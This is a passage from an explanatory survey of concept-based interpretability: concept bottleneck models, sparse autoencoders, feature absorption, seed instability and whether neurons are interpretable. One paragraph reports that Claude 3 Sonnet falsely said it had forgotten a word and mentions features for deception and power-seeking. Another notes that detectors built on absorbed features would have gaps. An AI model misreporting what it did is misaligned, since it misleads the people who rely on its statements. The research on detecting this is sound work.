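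Other repairs are based on the suspicion that models leak because the list of concepts is incomplete. A side channel gives the remaining information its own path from the input to the answer. This recovers accuracy, but Koh and colleagues point out that the user can no longer cleanly correct a single concept. If the side channel also carries information about the bone spur, deleting the spur from the bottleneck removes only part of its effect on the answer. Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, replace each score with a vector. The model computes one vector for the presence of the concept and one for its absence, and mixes them according to the predicted probability, so a user can correct the concept by selecting one of the two. The extra dimensions improve accuracy, but a vector has even more room than a single score for information that the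 concept's name doesn't cover.

### Concepts without hand-made labels

The bird dataset needs about 1.3 million attribute labels, which are unavailable for most other tasks. Later methods therefore used a language model such as GPT-3 to list the features of each class, for example "striped chest" for a sparrow. The vision-language model CLIP then scored every image by its similarity to each phrase. Because nobody has to label the attributes in each image, these models scale to large datasets such as ImageNet.

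The automatic lists have their own faults. Some contain concepts that no picture can show, such as "spicy" or "loud". Nor is there any guarantee that the network can detect the concepts it is supposed to use. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, identify a more basic problem. In many of these models, a matrix W_c turns the image's activation h into concept scores and a second matrix W_f turns the scores into class scores, so that

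class scores = W_f (W_c h) = (W_f W_c) h = W h

With enough concepts, the two matrices together can do whatever a single matrix W could do directly, almost regardless of what the concepts are. When Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, or with terms from Roman law such as "jurisprudentes", the models still had over 85% accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet, although their explanations would have used terms unrelated to the photographs.

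To fix this, they put a ReLU inside the first part so that the two parts no longer reduce to one matrix. This removes the algebraic shortcut but doesn't rule out leakage in general, since the knee models of Margeloiu and colleagues were deep nonlinear networks and still leaked under joint training. The comparison with random words is useful in itself, because if a model is as accurate with meaningless concepts as with sensible ones, its accuracy is no evidence that the sensible ones explain anything. Tapli and colleagues also propose checking before training whether each image activates a few concepts strongly or many weakly. Relevant concept lists tend to produce more concentrated activations.

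Another response is to start from what the network has already learned. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations for a large collection of images. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature has a direction in the space CLIP uses for both images and text, so they named it after whichever of the 20,000 most frequent English words had the most similar vector. They then used the named features as the bottleneck for four classification datasets, training only a new final linear layer for each. In one example, the features "colourful", "spheres" and "fence" led to the answer "ball pit".

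People judged these features more consistent than CLIP's own neurons after looking at the images that activated each one most strongly. Features that matched their assigned word less closely were less consistent, and their names were less accurate. The method always assigns the nearest word in the vocabulary, even if none fits, so a name with a poor match deserves little trust. It works only with CLIP or a similar model, because other networks have no text vectors to compare the features with.

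De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* with a four-step pipeline that can start from any trained image network.

1. A sparse autoencoder extracts features from the network's activations, and the researchers discard those that almost never activate.
2. GPT-4.1 proposes a name for each remaining feature after comparing ten images that activate it strongly with ten that do not. Half of the second group look similar to the first, which forces a more precise name. The name may not be the name of a class.
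3. GPT-4.1 then marks the concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images.
4. A new concept layer learns from these labels, and a sparse linear step computes the class from the concepts.

The researchers did not use the features themselves as the bottleneck, which would have saved the last two steps, because a name is only a hypothesis about a feature. Training a new layer on the labels brings the concept closer to its name, at least as GPT-4.1 applies the name, but the new concept may differ from the feature that the original network used. The finished model is therefore an interpretable replacement for that network, and its explanations may not hold for the original.

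To limit leakage, De Santis and colleagues restrict how many concepts may contribute to a decision. If hundreds of concepts each add a little, their small errors can together carry a lot of hidden information, and the few concepts a user sees account for little of the answer. They report that their model is more accurate than earlier bottleneck models on several datasets when all models have the same limit.

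### When a concept is missing

No list of concepts is certain to be complete, and a missing concept can make the others seem inconsistent as well as lower accuracy. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and uses two concepts, the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, one distance grows as the other shrinks. If the traveller dives into the ocean, both distances shrink, which makes no sense without the concept of depth.

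Their formal version compares directions in activation space. Take two known concepts r and l and a feature j that a sparse autoencoder has found. Let Z be the similarity between the two concepts' directions, and let S_r and S_l be the similarity of each concept to the feature. The three are frustrated if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S_r · S_l)

Frustration occurs when, for instance, both concepts are similar to the feature but point in opposing directions, although one would expect them to be similar to each other. Ordinary cosine similarity did not detect this reliably. The researchers therefore trained a separate unrestricted network on the same task and weighted directions by how strongly they affected that network's answer, giving the most weight to inputs about which it was uncertain.

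For a simplified setting, in which all relations are linear and all variables follow normal distributions, the paper derives the best accuracy that a classifier can reach with the known concepts alone:

accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) arctan √( (T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃) / (T₄ + σ²) )

T₁ is the signal in the known concepts. T₃ is the part of the missing concepts' signal that can be recovered from the known ones, T₄ is the rest of that signal, and σ² is the label noise. T₂ is positive if the recoverable part reinforces the known signal and negative if it opposes it. A missing concept that is related to the known ones can therefore do more harm than an unrelated one. Suppose T₁ = 3 and T₄ + σ² = 1. If the missing concept is unrelated, T₂ and T₃ are 0 and the accuracy is 83%. If it is related, with T₃ = 1, the accuracy is 88% for T₂ = 1.5 but only 75% for T₂ = −1.5.

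In 600 artificial datasets, frustration made bottleneck models less accurate and worsened their concept predictions, while an unrestricted network did equally well whether the missing concept opposed the known ones or reinforced them. In the first of two real tasks, detecting sarcasm in news headlines, the model initially used only "positive sentiment" and "negative sentiment", which oppose each other. Adding "sentiment intensity", which goes with both, reduced the frustration between them. In the second task, distinguishing gulls from terns, adding "solid wing pattern" had the same effect. Both results only just reached significance (p = 0.049), and the researchers knew the missing concepts beforehand. No one has yet tested whether the score can lead someone to a concept that nobody has thought of.

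### Open problems and language models

Missing concepts are one of many problems that Knab and colleagues consider unsolved. There is no standard test for leakage or for whether a concept responds to the right part of the input. Most bottleneck models also cannot represent the absence of a concept. A score of 0 for "warm-coloured chest" may mean that the chest is clearly grey, that there is little evidence of colour, or that the bird has its back to the camera. The expert who set c₂ to 0 in the sparrow example meant that the chest was clearly grey, but the model cannot distinguish this from the other two cases.

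A plain list of concept scores does not solve the binding problem. To recognise a game of tennis, a model has to represent a person, a racket, a ball and the relations between them. Researchers have tried scoring objects separately, using graphs of relations, and replacing the linear final step with logical rules. But the number of possible concepts grows exponentially with the number of objects and relations, which can make the bottleneck too long for people to read and so defeat its purpose.

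More than 80% of the works in the survey deal only with images. The approach extends fairly easily to text classification. For example, a model can rate a restaurant review as positive using concepts such as "amazing flavours" and "overpriced", and a language model can propose the list of concepts. The approach is harder to apply to models that write text, because the next word depends on grammar, names, facts and everything said before, and no list of readable concepts covers all of that. To address this, Sun and colleagues proposed a hybrid in 2025 that combines concepts with other components. If a hybrid's other components carry information past the concepts, then, as with any side channel, switching off a concept such as "toxic" may not stop the same information from reaching the output. Knab and colleagues consider it an open question whether generative models can offer the same guarantees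 as classifiers. They also leave open what a concept should explain in a generative model, since generated text results from many steps rather than a single decision.

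## Discovering concepts without labels

TCAV and most bottleneck models begin with a list of words, so they miss any distinction the network has learned that isn't on the list. Discovery methods first look for recurring patterns in the activations and name them afterwards.

### Clusters and parts

Early methods analysed images. Ghorbani and colleagues introduced automatic concept-based explanations (ACE) in 2019. ACE cuts the images of one class into segments, runs each segment through the network and clusters the segments whose activations are similar. A cluster of striped patches from zebra photographs is a candidate concept, and TCAV can measure how much the network's zebra prediction depends on it. Each segment belongs to a single cluster, so a patch with both stripes and grass counts as only one of them.

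CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues published in 2023, allows mixtures. It uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, work through for a related method called ICE. The activations of many image patches form the rows of a matrix Z. The method looks for two smaller matrices A and U, with no negative entries, that minimise

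‖Z − AU‖²

Each row of U is a concept direction, and each row of A lists how much of each concept a patch contains. In a layer with three neurons, the directions might be (2, 1, 0) for stripes and (0, 1, 3) for grass. A patch with the activation (2, 2, 3) then contains one unit of each. Because the amounts cannot be negative, concepts add up without cancelling each other, which tends to produce recognisable parts.

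In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) object that CRAFT finds a separate set of concepts for each class, so it cannot show that a network uses the same wheel concept for buses and cars. The network also doesn't compute its answer from these concepts, so CRAFT has to estimate how important each one is.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Non-negative factorisation suits activations that come straight from a ReLU, but the residual stream of a language model also has negative entries and may hold features in superposition. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Rao, De Santis and their colleagues used to find concepts for bottleneck models, can handle both because their feature directions may have negative entries and can outnumber the layer's dimensions.

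A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is present, and the decoder adds up the features' directions to rebuild the activation:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

ĥ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, fᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. The encoder has a separate vector eᵢ for each feature, because the best way to detect a feature among overlapping ones may differ from the direction that the feature adds. The numbers bᵢ and the vector b are learned offsets. Training minimises the average of

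L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

over a large collection of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, makes it costly to use many features, and λ sets how costly. The directions dᵢ must have length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve every strength and double every direction, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser.

The L1 penalty replaces a more natural one, the number of active features. As Barez and colleagues explain, that number has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't use it. The L1 penalty has a usable gradient, but it makes every feature look weaker than it is. If a single feature has a true strength of 2 and λ is 0.4, the loss is (2 − f)² + 0.4f, which is lowest at f = 1.8. With the same λ, a feature with a true strength of 0.2 or less is set to zero.

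Several variants avoid this shrinkage. A top-k autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. If k is 2 and the encoder produces 3, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5, the first two features keep their strengths and the others become 0. Batch top-k applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more features than a simple one. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each feature and leaves strengths above it unchanged. A gated autoencoder computes whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is.

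Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU reconstructs best at equal sparsity, while top-k is easier to set up because the designer chooses k directly, commonly between 32 and 150. They add that better reconstruction at equal sparsity does not reliably make an autoencoder more useful in practice.

All of these variants involve a trade-off between accuracy, readability and compute. Allowing more active features per input reduces the reconstruction error but makes each explanation longer. A larger dictionary can reduce the error without lengthening explanations, and can represent rarer concepts, but it takes more compute to train and tends to contain more dead features, which rarely or never activate. Once some features cover the common patterns, the rest may not improve the reconstruction. Restarting dead features from examples that the autoencoder reconstructs badly can help.

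### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2023, researchers showed that sparse autoencoders could find readable features in small language models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues tested whether the method also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They trained three autoencoders with an L1 penalty on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

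| Dictionary size | Dead features | Remaining features (approx.) | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

The researchers tested whether a feature's concept was present whenever the feature was active. A larger model, Claude 3 Opus, graded about 1,000 activations for each of four features, from 0 if the concept was irrelevant to the text to 3 if it clearly matched. Strong activations almost always matched. Weak ones matched less well; for example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. These four features had unusually simple meanings, but a random sample of features also scored higher than a random sample of neurons.

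Templeton and colleagues had no comparable test of whether a feature is active whenever its concept is present. They did check that the bridge feature responded to the opening of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

They tested one feature with the kind of test Räz recommends, using examples that fit only one of its possible names. The feature was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a short Python program, so it might have represented typing errors. But it did not respond to "rihgt" in an English sentence, and it responded to division by zero and invalid inputs in correctly spelled code. "Error in code" is therefore a better name than "typing error".

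The researchers then clamped features, fixing each feature's strength at a chosen value while the model ran. When they set the code-error feature to three times its highest normal value, the model produced an error message for a correct program. When they set it to minus five times that value and gave the model a faulty program, the model produced the output the program would have had without the fault. When they clamped an addition feature and gave the model a function that multiplies, the model described the function as adding its inputs and gave 3 as the result for 1 and 2. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

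These effects match the features' names, which the researchers chose without looking at the effects of clamping. But the clamped values are far outside the normal range, so the effects show more about what a direction can do to the model than about what the feature does in ordinary use. Ablation, which removes a feature, stays closer to ordinary use. In one example, the model has to choose between "sad" and "happy" to continue the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels". The two features whose removal most reduced the preference for "sad" were for wanting to be alone and for sadness, which are plausible steps towards the answer.

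Some of the features concerned deception, power-seeking and biological weapons. In one test, the researchers asked the model to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although a transformer cannot do this. When they clamped a feature for inner conflict to twice its maximum just before the answer, the model gave the word and said it could not forget it. This result comes from a single prompt, and the researchers warn against reading much into such features, since a model trained on many stories about liars will have a feature for lying even if the model itself does not lie.

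### How features get their names

Training gives each feature a direction but no name, and nobody can inspect millions of features by hand. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys automatic methods for describing features, most of which follow a procedure that Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023.

1. The researchers collect the passages on which the feature is most active.
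2. A language model reads them and writes a description, such as "references to the 1980s".
3. Another language model, the simulator, receives only this description and new text, and predicts how active the feature will be on each token.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

If a feature responds only to clauses about liability and its description is "legal clauses", the simulator will predict activity on every clause in a contract, so the score will be low. Bills and colleagues applied the procedure to all 307,200 neurons they studied in GPT-2 XL, and only about 1,000, or 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. A neuron can score low because the description is bad, because the simulator is bad at using it, or because no short description would fit. Templeton and colleagues found that features from their smallest dictionary scored significantly higher than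 neurons, which is some evidence that the low scores were partly due to the neurons themselves.

A high score is also ambiguous, since a capable simulator may guess well from a vague description. In simpler tests, the task is only to predict whether a passage would activate the feature at all, or to compare the feature's activity on passages with and without the concept. Feldhus and Kopf note that most automatic scores still measure only correlation, and they consider tests of the feature's effect on the output the most rigorous. For example, if a feature's description is "references to the 1980s", strengthening the feature should make such references more likely.

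Naming a feature from its strong activations can hide gaps in what it detects, because these examples exclude cases in which the feature should have been active but was not. A feature that responds to most cities but never to Paris would still get the description "cities". The contrasting examples in De Santis and colleagues' pipeline make a name more precise, but they reveal such a gap only if they happen to include Paris.

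### One concept, many features

The San Francisco column in the table shows feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several specific ones that point in similar directions. Someone trying to detect or remove "San Francisco" has one candidate feature in the smallest dictionary but must find eleven in the largest. Larger dictionaries also contain concepts that smaller ones lack. Near the bridge feature, for example, Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features in the two larger dictionaries that had no counterpart in the smallest.

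Whether a concept gets its own feature depends largely on how often it occurs. The chance of having one passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. With 12 million live features, a concept has to occur about once in 12 million tokens for an even chance, and a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. The reconstruction can still contain a concept that has no feature of its own, because several features can express it together. For example, "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" would be enough to identify New York City.

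This raises the question of whether any dictionary size is the right one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders could find a unique and complete list of basic features. To check for completeness, they added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Some of these features improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, so it had lacked information that the larger one contained.

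Leask and colleagues tested whether the features were basic by training a second autoencoder on the directions in another autoencoder's dictionary. Many directions turned out to be combinations of more general ones. For example, a feature for Einstein split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Small dictionaries therefore leave out some features, while large ones include combinations. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the dictionary size to suit the task or looking for basic units by other methods. If a rule mentions "scientist", that concept may be a separate feature in one dictionary but only a part of other features in another.

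### Absorption

When a feature splits, someone can still collect the resulting features. Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature stops responding to some of its cases, and a more specific feature responds to them instead.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose perpendicular unit vectors c and p represent "city" and "Paris". A text about Lyon has the activation c, and a text about Paris has c + p, since Paris is a city. If the dictionary has one feature for each direction, both are active on the text about Paris, and their strengths add up to 2. But if the Paris feature were instead the unit vector along c + p, it could reconstruct the activation by itself with a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41, while the city feature stayed at 0. The reconstruction would be just as accurate, and the penalty would be lower.

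The change can also happen gradually. If the Paris feature takes over a share δ of the city component, the strengths add up to

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

which is 2 for δ = 0, 1.62 for δ = 0.5 and 1.41 for δ = 1. Every step lowers the penalty, so training pushes towards full absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) gives a general proof for two features of which one is a special case of the other. The reconstruction stays perfect at every degree of absorption, and the penalty keeps falling as long as the special case sometimes occurs. A top-k rule creates a similar incentive, because using one feature instead of two leaves room for another.

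A safeguard that used such a feature as a detector would have unexplained gaps. The city feature activates only on cities, so it passes a test like the one Claude 3 Opus carried out, but it does not activate on Paris. Finding this problem requires testing whether a feature is active whenever its concept is present, which Templeton and colleagues could not do at scale.

Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced for language models in 2025, are designed to reduce absorption. Their name comes from the Russian nesting dolls. The dictionary contains several smaller dictionaries, for example the first 1,000 features, the first 4,000 and so on, and training adds up their reconstruction errors:

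L = Σₘ ‖h − ĥₘ‖² + sparsity term

Here ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features alone. The first features have to reconstruct well without the later, more specific ones, so training favors first features that represent general concepts and cover all the cases.

In the example, suppose the small dictionary contains "city" but not "Paris". On the text about Paris, it reconstructs (1 − δ)c with squared error 1 + δ². Full absorption raises that error from 1 to 2 but, with λ = 0.1, reduces the penalty by only 0.06, so it no longer lowers the total loss. If both dictionaries' errors count equally, the best value of δ is about 0.05, and the city feature keeps 95% of its strength on the text about Paris.

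Bussmann and colleagues reported less absorption in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, but slightly worse reconstructions. The method helps only when the general and the specific feature fall on different sides of a boundary. If "city" and "Paris" are both among the first 1,000 features, the extra terms don't discourage absorption between them. The designer still has to choose the sizes of the nested dictionaries, so the method leaves open Leask and colleagues' question of which size is right. General features tend to come first, but nothing in the loss records that Paris is a kind of city, and a system that reasons with these concepts would need that information.

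### Different seeds, different features

The features an autoencoder learns depend partly on the seed, which determines the random numbers that training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. With about 131,000 features for one of the MLPs in Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. They found the same dependence in several layers of three language models. Top-k autoencoders depended more on the seed than those with an L1 penalty, even at equal sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a list of the features that the model "truly" uses.

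In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that each feature in an autoencoder would have a similar counterpart in an independently trained one. Stable features, those likely to reappear, carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the model's output. Unstable features had little effect individually, and most responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

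However, in an artificial dataset with known features, dictionaries trained with different seeds learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but divided them up differently, so the unstable features were not just noise. For example, one dictionary might cover a plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both sets can describe every point in the plane, but no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the other. Comparing features one by one would find no match, even though both dictionaries cover the same plane.

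These results make the 30% figure less alarming for a general description of a model, since the features that matter most on average are also the most likely to reappear. They are less reassuring for safety, because dangerous requests may be rare, and a feature that matters only for them would have little effect on an average over ordinary text. It therefore makes sense to check whether a single feature reappears under other seeds before building a rule on it, and to consider the whole subspace if it does not.

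### How much of the behaviour the concepts account for

A dictionary can have stable, well-named features and still leave out much of what determines the model's answer. Kůr and colleagues describe this problem in one mathematical framework for ACE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders. Let g be the part of the network after the analysed layer, so that g(h) is the original output and g(ĥ) is the output from the reconstruction. They distinguish three errors, each a root mean square over the inputs.

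- The reconstruction error is the distance between h and ĥ.
- The fidelity error is the distance between g(h) and g(ĥ).
- The completeness error is the smallest output error that any function could achieve from the concept strengths alone.

They are related by

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L_g × reconstruction error

The first inequality holds because decoding the concepts and then applying g is one of the functions allowed in the definition of the completeness error. In the second, L_g is the largest factor by which g can magnify a change in its input. If the reconstruction is perfect, the concepts therefore contain all the information the output depends on.

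For imperfect reconstructions, the guarantee can be loose. If the output is 3h₁ + 4h₂, then L_g is 5, and a reconstruction error of 0.1 can change the output by up to 0.5. The change is that large only if the error points along (3, 4), and it is zero if the error points along (4, −3). When Kůr and colleagues tested several discovery methods on ResNet-50, the fidelity error was about a quarter of the upper limit just before the final layer and about a tenth at an earlier point, because most of the error lay in directions that had little effect on the output. We therefore can't infer from the 65% figure for Claude 3 Sonnet how much of the model's behaviour the features account for. The missing variance might hardly matter, or particular answers might depend on some of it.

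Users usually also want to know how much each concept contributed to the output. If the output is linear in the concepts, adding a concept to an empty input, removing it from the full input and multiplying its strength by the output's gradient all give the same contribution. These contributions add up to the reconstructed output, apart from a constant.

In a nonlinear network, the contributions of individual concepts may not add up to the output. For example, if the output is the product of two concept strengths, it is 1 when both concepts are present and 0 otherwise. Measured by adding each concept alone, the contributions total 0, but measured by removing each from the pair, they total 2, while the actual output is 1. Concept contributions are therefore hard to define for a conjunction, even when both concepts are known exactly. The framework also has an upper limit for the gap between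 the summed contributions and the output, but for the nonlinear decoder in the ResNet-50 test, that limit was 100 to 1,000 times or more the actual error, too loose to be useful in practice.

These guarantees do not ensure that the concepts are meaningful. A method that returned the layer's neurons unchanged as its "concepts" would have zero reconstruction error, even if the neurons were uninterpretable. Kůr and colleagues therefore leave the meaning of concepts to a separate evaluation.

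FaCT, an image classifier by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, closes the gap between the reconstruction and the model by making the reconstruction part of the model. A top-k autoencoder with 8,192 or 16,384 features sits between two layers, and the later layers receive only ĥ. These layers are of a special kind called B-cos. Each unit multiplies an ordinary weighted sum by a factor that shrinks as the angle between the input and the unit's weights grows. For any given input, each layer then acts like a matrix, and so does the whole chain of layers, which means that the score for a class is an exact sum:

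class score = contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + …

In one photograph, a concept for yellow accounts for 4.3% of the score for "school bus". Because all classes share the same concepts, these concepts can also help explain mistakes. When the model classified a basketball picture as volleyball, concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to the scores for both classes. Adding the autoencoder to the B-cos networks reduced their accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3%.

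The researchers tested the contributions by deleting concepts in order of importance. The class score and accuracy fell faster when they ranked concepts by their exact contributions rather than by earlier estimates of importance. In one layer, accuracy collapsed after they deleted only a few concepts, which contributed to every decision. Ranking by exact contributions still beat the alternatives when they left those concepts in place.

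Deleting "yellow" would not necessarily lower the score for "school bus" by exactly 4.3%, even though the concepts' contributions add up exactly. The matrix depends on the input, so the deletion also changes the weights of the remaining concepts.

Naming the concepts also remains a separate problem. In a study with 38 volunteers, people found FaCT's concepts much easier to interpret than the channels of an ordinary B-cos network. But when the researchers used an automatic method to name the concepts in the basketball picture, the best of its three suggestions for the concept they describe as limbs was "flexible".

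## Whether single neurons or learned directions are the right units

Sparse autoencoders have problems, such as absorption and features that change with the random seed, but researchers accepted them because the network's own neurons seemed worse. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got a 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Superposition offered an explanation for why neurons were so hard to interpret, which gave researchers a reason to train a second network to separate the features. In 2026, several researchers argued that neurons are much more interpretable than this, at least in recent language models.

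### What the theory of superposition establishes

Superposition can work. Suppose a single number h = f₁ − f₂ stores two features, whose strengths f₁ and f₂ are never negative and are rarely both above zero. ReLU(h) then recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, except when both features are active. A decoder without the ReLU does much worse. If the features are independent and have equal variance, its best estimate of f₁ is h/2 plus a constant, which leaves half of f₁'s variance unexplained.

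Whether a layer "stores" a feature therefore depends on the decoder, and Shi and colleagues organise the theory around this point. To recover every possible combination of k active features, a single linear map needs a width that grows almost as fast as k², while sparse optimisation needs a width that grows in proportion to k, up to a logarithmic factor. For certain families of true-or-false tasks, a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute all the tasks than a layer needs to store their results. The number of features that fit into a layer can therefore overstate how many the network can compute with.

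All of these results start from a known list of features. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, so researchers estimate the features with a method such as a sparse autoencoder. Treating the resulting dictionary as proof of superposition would be circular, because the method assumes superposition. The dictionary's evaluation scores don't prove it either. Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

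### What a neuron does in a language model

In the recent debate, "neuron" means a unit inside a transformer's MLP. In many current models, neuron i computes its activation aᵢ from the incoming vector h, and the MLP's update m is the sum of all the neurons' contributions:

aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ·h) × (uᵢ·h)

m = Σᵢ aᵢ wᵢ

The vectors gᵢ, uᵢ and wᵢ are learned weights, and SiLU is a smooth variant of the ReLU. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector, wᵢ, to the residual stream. The activation can be negative because uᵢ·h can be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts a multiple of wᵢ. The two signs of the activation are the neuron's poles, and they can have different meanings.

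The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations would change what the layer computes. Training may therefore align concepts with neurons, which fits the result of Bau and colleagues' rotation test on image networks. The update m and the residual stream have no such special axes.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this difference between the MLP's activations and its output had distorted earlier comparisons. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that suffice for a particular behaviour. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is".

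1. For each unit, multiply the difference between its activations on the two sentences by the gradient of the model's preference for the correct verb. If a neuron has an activation of 3 on "The parents" and 1 on "The parent", and the gradient is 0.2, its score is 0.4. The researchers averaged these scores over 300 pairs of sentences.
2. Keep the k units with the highest scores as the circuit.
3. On 40 new pairs, fix all units outside the circuit at their average activation and measure how much of the preference survives. Then do the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving the rest alone.

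If P is the preference that remains in a given case, the two measures are

faithfulness = (P_circuit − P_none) / (P_model − P_none)

completeness = (P_rest − P_none) / (P_model − P_none)

where P_none is the preference when every unit is fixed. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. If the full model prefers the right verb by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.8, the rest alone by 0.2, and P_none is 0, the values are 0.95 and 0.05.

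Earlier work usually treated the entries of m as the "neurons". When Arora and colleagues used the activations aᵢ instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They closed the remaining gap to sparse autoencoders with RelP, which computes the gradient on a linearised copy of the model and needs one backward pass instead of the older method's ten. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

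They also studied a task in which the model has to name the capital of the state that a city belongs to. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step from the city to its state, and steering these groups changed the model's answer.

Subject-verb agreement in template sentences is a narrow test, and a small circuit may still consist of neurons that nobody can describe. But the result removes one practical argument for dictionaries, that circuits made of neurons would be far too large. Neurons also have no reconstruction error, because they are part of the model.

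### Cammarata's case against superposition

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped develop the idea of superposition, but he now thinks the field misread its main examples.

The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata describes it as a detector of V shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases are the kind of test Räz recommends, since only "V shapes", and not "cats and cars", predicts the response to pool tables. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata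 revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

Another example was a circuit in the same network, in which a car feature seemed to spread over a set of dog neurons, as if stored there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

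He also retrained the network with later improvements in architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%, though this is by his own judgement. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had several specific ones. This is his most telling evidence, because a shortage of room also led Elhage and colleagues' toy networks to overlap unrelated features when the features were rare.

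To explain the neurons that still look mixed, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns new patterns during training by building on those it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call it polysemantic. Another neuron responded to "pr", to some Bengali text and to apparently random strings in web addresses. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" there too.

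In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He contrasts these figures with his own 2023 OpenAI project, which found 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the figures are not directly comparable, and the table shows why.

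| Assessment | Model | Criterion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 307,200 neurons | The project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL, random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits | One main job per pole, offshoots allowed | Roughly 90% |

The middle row, from Hindustan Times, is the closest to a fair comparison. GPT-2 XL has not changed since 2023, so the increase from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a more lenient standard or both. A difference between the models explains at most the remaining 20 points, and even that is uncertain because the last row counts poles.

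### Objections and the technical paper

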